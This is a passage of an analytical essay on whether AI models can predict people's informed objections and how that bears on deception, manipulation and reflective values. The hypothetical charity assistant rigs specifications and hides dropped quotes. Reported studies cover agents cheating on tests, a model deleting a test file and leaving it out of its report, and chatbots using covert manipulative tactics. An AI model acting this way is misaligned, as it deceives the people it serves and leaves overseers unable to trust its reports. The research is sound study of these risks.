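An average rating also doesn't show how much people's reactions vary, which a deceiver would want to know. A rating of 4 could mean that everyone minds somewhat, or that half of people are outraged and the rest don't care. Individual reactions seem to be harder to predict. None of the six models that Pohl and colleagues tested could infer people's starting views, and o3 rarely worked out what a target valued if the target volunteered nothing. But the charity's purchasing assistant often wouldn't need to know the director personally. It could hide whatever she has a fair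 chance of minding, and for that it mostly needs to know what directors in general mind.

Strimling and colleagues' scenarios also involve familiar behavior that happens in the open. Anyone can picture a person singing in a lift, but the director could object to a rigged specification only after someone explained what it was and how it harmed her. The ratings therefore show that models can predict ordinary disapproval well, but they are weaker evidence of how well models would predict informed objections to something new.

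### What models admit when asked

Researchers often catch AI agents cheating on tests of programming ability. Some agents have searched a project's version history for information about later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. An agent that does this may know it is cheating, or it may treat the history as one more place to look things up. NIST, the US government's standards institute, counts cases of cheating without trying to determine which is true. It cites work in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests and found that more capable models generally cheated more. So cheating probably isn't just a failure to understand the task, though more capable models are also better at finding shortcuts.

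Researchers can learn more by asking the model what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to answer truthfully. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had given its main answer, the researchers asked it for a *confession*, a separate report that listed everything the answer should have achieved, including things the user had only implied, and assessed whether it had done so. Another model scored the confession for honesty alone. This score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the first model lost no reward by admitting that it had broken an instruction.

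In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact. It labelled the sentences with the required word counts anyway, which could have fooled a careless grader. In its confession, it wrote that it had tried to meet the requirement and failed.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it didn't confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of all cases, and about 22% if it broke them in a fifth. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model confessed to nearly 90% of violations in some of the hacking tests.

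OpenAI found that almost all the missing confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't recognised its mistake. When the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions, the model came to exploit the grader in its main answers, which scored better while becoming less accurate. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

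The training used relatively little data and computation, so it probably drew on what the model already knew about users' wishes instead of teaching it much. This is good evidence that models can recognise conduct that people didn't want. But the model confesses after it answers, so it may identify the problem only when it reviews what it wrote.

People's objections also don't always match their instructions. The chef's correspondent might not care about a sentence that is one word short, but the charity's director would care a great deal about the dropped quotes, even though she never told the assistant to keep them. A confession should cover the dropped quotes if the model lists "show the director every quote" among the things she implied. Checking whether the model lists it would be a fair test of how well it predicts her objections.

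### What models write while manipulating someone

Reasoning that a model writes as it acts is better evidence of what it knows at the time. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 situations, such as choosing between a safe savings account and a riskier investment. In each of four turns, the model wrote down its thoughts, hidden from the user, and then its reply. Another model compared the two and scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics.

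Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average total scores above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower than these four, although it is about as capable. The most common tactics across all the models were flattering users to win their trust, claiming to share their goals while pursuing a different one, and posing as neutral. No model flatly denied something a user experienced or defended a claim after the user pointed out the error.

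The researchers' instructions explain most of why the models posed as neutral, even though this looks like a sign that they expected trouble if the user learned the truth. The researchers gave each model a hidden goal and a list of the user's weaknesses, and forbade it to mention the goal. They then asked it to write down the user's state, whether its last tactic had worked and what it would try next. A reaction model is enough to answer all of these questions. Since the instructions already required secrecy, the model didn't need to work out for itself that the user would object to the goal.

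The scores are also rough. The researchers told the judge to award points for even the faintest sign of a planned tactic, and its scores correlated only moderately with human raters' scores (0.46). They told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI targeted one of its weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how well the tactics would work on people.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of what models know. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective, respect the user's autonomy and avoid emotional intervention. Its average score for making users dependent on it fell by 1.4 points, and its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.0. The instruction was a strong hint, but the model still had to recognise which of its usual behaviours violated it. Its scores for vagueness and posing as neutral went up, perhaps because the judge mistook caution for manipulation.

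### What researchers can read inside a model

A model's written thoughts may leave out things that influence it, so researchers also examine its internal activity. They often divide this activity into *features*, patterns that each become active for a particular kind of content, and label each feature by the text that activates it. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's behaviour changes.

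*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that when researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature for secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the model planned in its private notes to lie to the user and keep a secret. It also reports that asking the model to forget something reliably produced an untruthful reply, and that a feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that reply. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists further features for secrecy, confidentiality and disclosure, and examines how altering features related to deception changes a model's behaviour.

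These experiments show that a model's representation of secrecy can affect whether it deceives. But people often keep secrets that nobody would object to, such as a surprise party for a friend who will probably be delighted to find out. A secrecy feature could be just as active for the party as for the dropped quotes.

The labels can also be wrong. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined such features in transcripts of models lying in a game and concealing insider trading. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive in most of the examples, even when the lying was obvious. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a model lacks some piece of knowledge just because the feature they expected is inactive.

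*Rift* (2026) measures, without using labels, the rank of a model's internal activity, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. The rank was higher for every lie the model invented than for the matching truthful answer. It was higher still when the researchers told the model to make the lie sound natural so that the user would never suspect. Hiding a lie may take extra internal work, but the instructions for hiding it were also longer, which can raise the rank by itself. The measure could help overseers notice lies, but not determine whether anyone would object to them.

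The most relevant readings come from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. During training, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test that had been working. The model deleted that test's file rather than fix the problem, reasoning that deleting a file was different from modifying one and that this file was redundant. It later reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion.

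Anthropic examined the model with a tool that describes internal activity in words, like the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. Just after the deletion, the descriptions included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active as the model deleted the file, as were features suggesting that the action might be illegal or harmful. The model's written reasoning never mentioned grading, although its instructions stated what would earn most of its reward.

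This is probably the closest anyone has come to showing that a model represents its conduct as unwanted and then leaves it out of a report. The descriptions alone would be weak evidence, because anyone who read the transcript could guess that deleting a test might bring a penalty. Li and colleagues also found that a model describing another model's internal activity often answers from its own knowledge. The rule-breaking feature supports the descriptions because it comes from a different method. But that method found no feature for awareness of a grader, which Anthropic attributes to gaps in its set of features. Anthropic also calls the phenomenon rare. Carlsmith's warning about selection applies too, because researchers are more likely to notice and report the readings that make sense to them.

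The descriptions also concern a penalty, which isn't the same as an objection. To worry about a penalty, the model needs to predict what a grader will do, which a reaction model can do. If the grader has to notice the deletion first, the model also needs a suspicion model. The model doesn't need to know why a programmer would mind losing a working test.

### Does the objection affect what the model hides?

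Anthropic didn't test whether the model's apparent concern about grading affected what it did. The model might have left the deletion out of its report because it predicted that someone would object, or because the task was about five tests and all five now passed. Researchers could investigate this by turning down the rule-breaking feature and checking whether the model mentioned the deletion more or less often.

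Anthropic ran a similar experiment to test whether a model's representation of being observed affects its behaviour. In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity associated with tests, with monitoring and with behaving differently when unobserved, and suppressed unrelated patterns for comparison. Suppressing the relevant patterns moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help people with harmful requests. Deception of users increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

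Some indirect evidence suggests that a general sense of what people condemn can influence a model. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write flawed code and found that the models also declared themselves to be Nazis. Flawed code and Nazism have little in common except that people disapprove of both, so the training seems to have affected something broader than coding. The experiment is weak evidence about concealment, though, because a model that announces it is a Nazi isn't hiding its views.

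A more direct test would have to separate people's objections from penalties, which usually go together in training. Suppose a coding assistant deletes an old file while fixing a program and then reports to a user who can undo its work. The user's earlier messages imply in some runs that she relies on the file and in others that she has no use for it. Separately, the instructions state either that a grader will penalise deletions or that it will ignore them. The user reads every report equally carefully.

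An assistant that hid the deletion of a user's file only when the grader would penalise it would be avoiding a penalty. If it also hid the deletion when there was no penalty but the user needed the file, it would be acting on a prediction that she would object. The researchers would have to leave her preference unstated, because an assistant could follow a stated rule without predicting anything. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this.

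### Using knowledge of objections to avoid manipulation

An AI can also use what it knows about people's objections to avoid manipulating them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls it a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or in a way it expects would upset them if they learned about it. Its definition of deception similarly covers attempts to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening".

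Both passages rely on something very close to an informed objection. If the purchasing assistant applied the test, it would predict that the director would be upset about the dropped quotes, and it would show them to her. It could ignore the fact that one supplier's name kept recurring, because that supplier was the cheapest. A suspicion model does not help it apply the test, because the test concerns what she would think if she learned the truth, however unlikely she is to learn it.

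The test allows an AI to choose what to emphasise. In Anthropic's example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time. Most people probably wouldn't be upset to learn that it chose this point out of kindness. But the director would be furious to learn that an assistant had emphasised its favourite supplier's fast delivery to distract her from the price.

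The test will sometimes flag influence that isn't manipulative. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, people disapproved of a political campaign for using a chatbot even when it only gave information. Anthropic offers the test as a rule of thumb, so a model can treat such disapproval as a reason to reconsider, not as proof of manipulation. The test can also miss real manipulation. A model that has learned to flatter people because they rated flattery highly may not represent its flattery as an attempt to influence anyone, and would then have nothing to apply the test to.

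An assistant that predicts the director would be upset about the dropped quotes could also use the prediction to hide the omission more carefully. Before the assistant reports to her, overseers could ask it to list everything it did that would upset her, and then compare the list with the report. They would have to reward the list only for honesty, as OpenAI did with confessions, or the assistant would have a reason to leave the omission out of both.

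## How close is knowing people's objections to knowing their reflective values?

Suppose the charity's purchasing assistant could predict every informed objection the director would raise. It would know that she would be furious about the dropped quotes, the rigged specification and anything else it might do for its favourite supplier. But it might not know which supplier she would choose after thinking it over. How much it would know about her choice depends on which plans its predictions cover, whose objections they include, and how long those people have had to think.

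### From objections to choices

An objection shows that the director rejects a plan, but not what she would have chosen instead. This matters less if the assistant can also predict her objections to choosing one option over another, such as whether she would object on learning that it had bought from supplier A when B was available. If she objected whenever she preferred the other supplier, however slightly, her objections across every pair would reveal her complete ranking of the suppliers.

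Most people let small differences pass. Suppose she complains only when a choice leaves her more than £50 worse off, by her own valuation of price, quality, wages and everything else. Option A is worth £100 to her and B is worth £80, so she wouldn't complain about getting B instead of A. A third option, C, is worth £45. She would complain about getting C when A was available, a loss of £55, but not when B was available, a loss of £35. The assistant can infer from this difference that she prefers A to B, even though she would never complain about getting B instead. With enough options to compare, it could work out her whole ranking.

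It could also measure her trade-offs. Suppose she never complains about an extra £50, whatever the reason, and complains about a fair-paying supplier only when a low-paying one is more than £350 cheaper. Then fair wages on that order are worth £300 to her, which is the £350 minus the £50 she would have ignored anyway.

This works only if her tolerance stays the same. If she is more lenient when she is tired, the assistant has to decide which complaints reflect her values and which reflect her mood, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no one can settle such questions from behaviour alone. A deceiver also has little reason to collect these comparisons, because her slight preference between two other suppliers doesn't help it predict whether she would resist its plan.

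### The plans an agent considers

The assistant mostly needs to predict objections to its own plans, all of which favour the same supplier. Suppose every plan it considers overcharges the charity and shuts out other bidders, and the director would object to all of them. Her reason might be the wasted money or the unfairness. The assistant would predict the same objections either way, so it can hide the right facts without knowing which reason is correct.

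The two explanations predict different responses to a plan that shuts out other bidders but saves money. The director will accept the plan if she cares only about the charity's money and object if she cares about fairness. An assistant that could predict her response to any plan, including plans it would never carry out, would know more about her reasons than its scheme required.

An assistant can use predicted objections to test options, but it still has to think of the options. For example, a charity's director might want to share a warehouse with another charity more than she wants any saving on printer paper. If the idea never occurs to her, she won't object that nobody suggested it. The assistant could ask itself whether she would mind learning that it had ignored the possibility, but only after thinking of the possibility itself.

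### After an afternoon's thought

An informed objection is one the director makes when she knows the facts but hasn't reflected further. More thought could change her view in either direction, as these invented cases show.

| What she learns about the purchase | Her first response | Her view after an afternoon's thought |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier costs more but pays its workers fairly | Objects to the price | Accepts it |
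| The supplier is the cheapest but pays its workers badly | Doesn't object | Objects to the wages |
| The assistant rigged the specification | Objects | Still objects |

Predicting a broader set of objections would close this gap only if the set included those she would raise after the afternoon. To predict those, the assistant would have to work out how deliberation would change her mind, which means predicting her reflective values. In an intermediate case, she might object to an assistant that acted on her first response when it could tell she would regret it. An assistant that predicted this objection would know that her first response was unreliable, but not what to do instead.

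The line between knowing people's objections and knowing their reflective values is also blurred. An informed objection to buying the cheapest paper requires understanding the consequences of buying it. To understand them, a person might have to imagine living on the wages the supplier pays, which is already a form of deliberation.

Some deceivers have a reason to predict an auditor's considered view. If her visit would lead to a month-long inquiry, her judgement at the end of that month would decide whether the scheme is stopped. The more carefully people are likely to examine a plan after discovering it, the closer the knowledge useful to a deceiver comes to knowledge of their reflective values.

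### Whose objections count

A deceiver needs to know only the objections of people who could stop its scheme, such as the charity's director, a trustee or an auditor. The people who depend on the charity's services would also object to wasting its money, but a deceiver could ignore them because they have no access to the charity's accounts and no say in its purchasing. An assistant trying to do right by the charity would have to consider them too.

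Knowing everyone's objections wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the director rejects any supplier over budget, one trustee rejects any that pays badly, and another rejects any that has traded for less than three years. If every supplier fails one of these tests, the assistant can predict every objection and still have no acceptable choice. Someone has to decide whose objection to override, and that decision also depends on values.

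### Does manipulation already involve reflective values?

All these gaps would matter less if manipulating someone meant knowingly leading her away from what she would want on reflection. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but on most accounts it is possible to manipulate someone while knowing very little about what she values.

Robert Goodin's definition in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) comes closest to the idea of an informed objection. As City Ethics' *Summer Reading* reports, he defined manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what they presumably want. By this definition, the assistant manipulates the director when it drops the cheaper quotes, because this deceives her and she would presumably want to see them. But the definition doesn't require the assistant to know what she wants. It might have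 learned only that she approves invoices faster when no other quotes are attached. Dowding and his colleagues similarly judge how manipulative an influence is by supposing that someone disclosed it.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They count influence as covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their definition doesn't refer to the target's values. An AI can use a reaction model to find the weakness and a suspicion model to help keep the influence covert.

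In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because manipulation can happen in plain view. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. The daughter may see what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel the trip. Klenk also objects that, under this definition, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation when the customer notices it, even though the salesman did the same thing either way. Defenders of the definition can call the noticed trick a failed attempt at manipulation, but the father's attempt can succeed even when his daughter sees what he is doing.

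These counterexamples matter little for an AI that has to stay unnoticed, since it will hide its influence anyway, but more for people who want an AI to avoid manipulation. For example, an assistant that told the director about every quote could still nag her into choosing its favourite.

The target's values matter more directly if manipulation consists of giving people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions, as *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) proposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle counts a belief as faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Barnhill's version adds that the result is typically not in the target's interest. Suppose the assistant talks at length about its favourite supplier's fast delivery. To decide whether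 this is manipulation, we need to know how much delivery speed should matter to the director compared with price, which depends largely on what she values.

Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether the manipulator's own standards determine what is faulty. For Noggle and Claudia Mills, manipulators try to influence people through reasons or feelings that they themselves consider bad or inappropriate, so a manipulator must have some idea of what a good reason would be. Others, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which the assistant could manipulate the director even if it had no idea that delivery speed was a poor reason to choose a supplier.

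Klenk's account of manipulation requires even less. On it, an agent manipulates someone if it aims to make her do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. An assistant that sends short invoices on Friday afternoons because they get approved meets this condition, since it would send them whether or not they gave the director any useful information. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he now calls it indifference, because "carelessness" suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers. In an earlier paper, he argued that newsfeed algorithms manipulate users in this sense.

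His account of manipulation covers many cases, including parents who get small children to do things without explaining why. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. People who use "manipulation" as a criticism may find his account too broad.

Even human manipulators may not know that they are manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but has no conscious intention of doing so. Similarly, trial and error can produce screen designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* deals with such cases by asking whether the influence is accidental, instead of whether anyone intended it. A system's influence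 isn't accidental if it results from what the system optimises for.

### Why avoiding manipulation takes more knowledge

An agent can disregard the director's reasons without knowing what they are, but it needs some idea of them to choose a method because that method reveals her reasons. So avoiding manipulation may take more knowledge of her values than manipulating her does.

Stuart Armstrong's *How much can value learning be disentangled* gives a further reason to expect this. He argues that explaining and manipulating involve the same activities. An honest expert simplifies, leaves out details and emphasises whatever will help people understand, and a clever manipulator does the same. Requiring the truth doesn't separate them, since true statements can mislead. Armstrong concludes that the only difference is whether the listener understands better afterwards.

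A commenter on Armstrong's post shows that even a better understanding may not be enough. To apply the example to the charity, suppose the director thinks that switching to supplier A would save £1,000 a year and switching to B would save £2,000. The true figures are £500 and £667, so she is too hopeful about both but right that B is better. The assistant shows her accurate records of what B has saved other customers and tells her nothing about A. She lowers her estimate for B to £667, still expects £1,000 from A, and chooses A. Her beliefs are now more accurate, but the charity saves £167 a year less than it would have with B.

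To avoid this, an honest assistant must know which decision she is making and what she wants from it. An assistant trying to get A chosen would only need to know that the records put people off B.

A manipulator can also check its results more easily than an assistant that tries to follow a user's reflective values. Suppose an assistant can fit only five of 20 facts about a purchase into its summary for a user, which gives it 15,504 possible selections. If it wants her approval, it can try different summaries and see which ones she approves. If it wants her to decide as she would with all 20 facts and plenty of time, her approval doesn't show whether it succeeded. Developers would have the same problem in training it, because they could easily score approval but would seldom know what she would have decided with more information.

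Another commenter on Armstrong's post thinks this makes the problem sound harder than it is, because teachers measure understanding all the time. The commenter suggests defining good explanation and allowing only that, instead of listing every form of manipulation. A reply points out that some religious groups see secular schooling as indoctrination, so people have to use some of their values to judge what counts as a good explanation. But they may not need all of them. Armstrong suggests banning the most extreme practices and giving AI systems values close enough to ours that they have little reason to manipulate us.

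He makes a similar argument about designing AI to have little impact on the world. He thinks no design can achieve this without using human values, because they determine which impacts matter. The charity's director would much rather lose a paper order than the donor list, even though cancelling the order affects several tonnes of goods and deleting the list affects almost nothing physical.

Other safety researchers accept that a safe assistant needs some knowledge of values, but think it needs far less than a full account because it can ask. If two suppliers would take the charity in different directions, the assistant can explain what would follow from each and let the director choose, as a conscientious human assistant would. If her answer would depend on the order of the questions, it can ask how she would like them presented. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can choose at random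 or take an average. It has to recognise which decisions she would want to make herself, but it doesn't need to know how she would make them.

This seems right for most purchasing decisions. It works less well as the assistant gets better at predicting her answers. If the assistant knows that one wording will lead her to choose A and another B, it can't ask without influencing her choice. Asking how she wants to be asked raises the same problem.

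### Why counsel and manipulation are hard to separate

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone can define the difference between counsel and manipulation precisely enough to build it into an advanced AI. He thinks people ordinarily tell the two apart by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we see Bob as the real cause of the result.

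Byrnes argues that this way of thinking treats a person's desires as if nothing caused them, when they depend on her biology, her circumstances and what other people have told her. The better an observer can predict how these things affect her, the less sense it makes to ask which desires are truly her own. He adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

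He considers several ways to define the difference without relying on free will. Developers could penalise an AI for making people's values differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. But true information can also change what people want. The director might stop wanting the cheapest paper if she learned that children make it, and a good assistant should tell her that they do.

Alternatively, developers could build an AI that informs people but doesn't care what they end up wanting. Byrnes finds this closer to the ordinary idea of honest advice. But he objects that an AI can't explain something new and difficult unless it cares whether people understand it. It would have to notice their confusion and look for better explanations. What people understand affects what they want, so the AI would be working towards a particular change in their minds.

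A third possibility is to distinguish counsel from manipulation by whether the AI moves a person towards or away from what she would conclude on her own, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The definition of manipulation would then include her reflective values. Byrnes thinks the idea deserves consideration, but he doesn't know how to train an AI to have such an abstract motive.

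He worries that an AI with a strong goal and a vague aversion to manipulation would gradually talk people into sharing its goal, while seeing each step as helpful advice. People do this too. They buy books about winning friends and influencing people, but few would buy one about manipulating people into liking them.

In the discussion of Byrnes's post, one reader argues that a precise definition probably exists. The reader expects a capable mind to divide a problem among parts that each have their own goal. If these parts kept overwriting one another's goals, the mind could never finish anything complicated, so any very capable AI must have found a way for them to cooperate without manipulation. Byrnes replies that the brain has no such separate parts, and that people keep their main goal in the background while they work on a smaller one. The argument is some reason to expect that a definition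 exists, but the reader doesn't offer one.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with advanced AI that would learn in a brain-like way, and he makes no claim about language models. A vague concept may be enough for many practical purposes. For example, people can see that a rigged specification isn't counsel without having a theory of free will. Vagueness is most a problem when an AI searches through thousands of ways to influence someone, because it may find the cases where people's ordinary judgements are least reliable.

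### Changing people until they stop objecting

An agent that expects an objection can hide its plan or change the person who would object. Suppose that over a year the assistant sends the director articles about the hidden costs of cheap suppliers, praises her when she puts loyalty before price, and mentions every late delivery by a rival. By December, she sees nothing wrong with paying more. If an auditor then showed her the quotes the assistant had dropped, she might not mind. The assistant would then face no informed objection, although she would have objected strongly in January.

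Byrnes notes that brainwashed people are, by definition, happy to have been brainwashed, so we should ask for their judgement beforehand. But a person's earlier judgement isn't always better. The director may have been wrong in January to care so little about loyalty, and the articles may have taught her something. An assistant that protected her January values from every change would stop her from learning. To distinguish learning from corruption, we need some idea of what she would endorse after careful deliberation, and we can't learn that from her objections on any one date.

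AI systems might corrupt people's values by accident. Image classifiers that work well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on unusual ones, and some safety researchers suspect that human values similarly give sensible answers only in situations fairly close to those in which they developed. A helpful AI could give people new powers faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or offer them entertainment they couldn't resist. If it searched for whatever the director liked best, it might find something that exploited a flaw in her judgement. If she asked for a moral argument about loyalty to suppliers, it might give her one that was very convincing but wrong.

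Other people could also use AI to change a person's values deliberately. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether she has adopted the new values or started doing what the attacker wants. An AI trying to protect her would have the harder job of distinguishing manipulation from useful discussion. It could block all outside arguments, but then she would miss the good ones. People who are certain that their values need no improvement lose little by blocking arguments, which gives them an advantage over people who are still thinking.

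Some researchers consider this comparison with image classifiers too pessimistic, because people can reason carefully and notice when an argument leads to an absurd conclusion. This often protects them against manipulation by other people. But reasoning and intuition can go wrong in the same direction, as the success of cults suggests, and a capable AI could search much harder than a person could for arguments that get past both.

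Another objection is that a person's values can't be mistaken if they are the standard of what is good for her. One answer is that her responses to very unfamiliar situations may be close to random, and nobody has much reason to treat a random response as what she really values. An AI that shared her wish not to be corrupted would try not to corrupt her, but it would still have to recognise corruption. Some researchers who consider other safety problems more urgent agree that deliberating well is hard, and much harder than manipulating someone's values.

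There is little evidence so far that chatbots can change people this much. Covert argument about basic income barely changed attitudes. Open political conversations had larger effects, but these had mostly faded months later. A capable agent with years of access to one person might change that person more, but nobody has tested this.

Such an agent would need to know what changes the director's mind, but not what she would want on reflection. It might not even need to predict her objections. For example, if developers trained an assistant to receive as few complaints as possible, the training could favour any behaviour that made users less inclined to complain.

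### Is there one answer to what someone would want on reflection?

People's reflective values may not be well defined. Byrnes raises this possibility and refers readers to Carlsmith's work on idealised values. Someone with unlimited time to think might go mad or reach a conclusion that would horrify her now, and some people might never arrive at true beliefs however long they thought.

The same problem can arise in a single afternoon. The director may decide that the charity should pay more if she starts with the suppliers' wage records, but that every spare pound should go to its services if she starts with the waiting list for them. She could be careful and well informed in both cases. To treat one conclusion as her real view, we would need a reason to prefer the way of deliberating that led to it, and her existing values may not provide one.

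She could choose the method herself, for example by asking to see both sets of documents and discuss them with a trustee. This respects her judgement, but her choice of method might also depend on how the assistant presented the alternatives.

A more promising reply is to rely only on conclusions that many good methods share. Yudkowsky takes this approach in his proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, which a commenter quotes under Armstrong's post. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be, then follow the results where they converge. Armstrong has long criticised the proposal, particularly its reliance on extrapolating people's values.

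Suppose the director could spend the afternoon in 100 different but equally careful ways. She might condemn the rigged specification in 98 of them, and choose the fair-paying supplier in 60 and the cheapest in 40. Her reflective values would then be clear about the specification and unclear about the supplier. She would also have objected to the specification as soon as she heard about it. If this pattern is common, an AI that can predict people's objections knows much of what they would conclude about fraud and other plain wrongs, but far less about how they would settle difficult trade-offs.

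The purchasing assistant doesn't have to resolve any of this to deceive the director. If the auditor comes, she will deliberate in only one of those 100 ways, and the assistant may be able to influence which documents she reads first.
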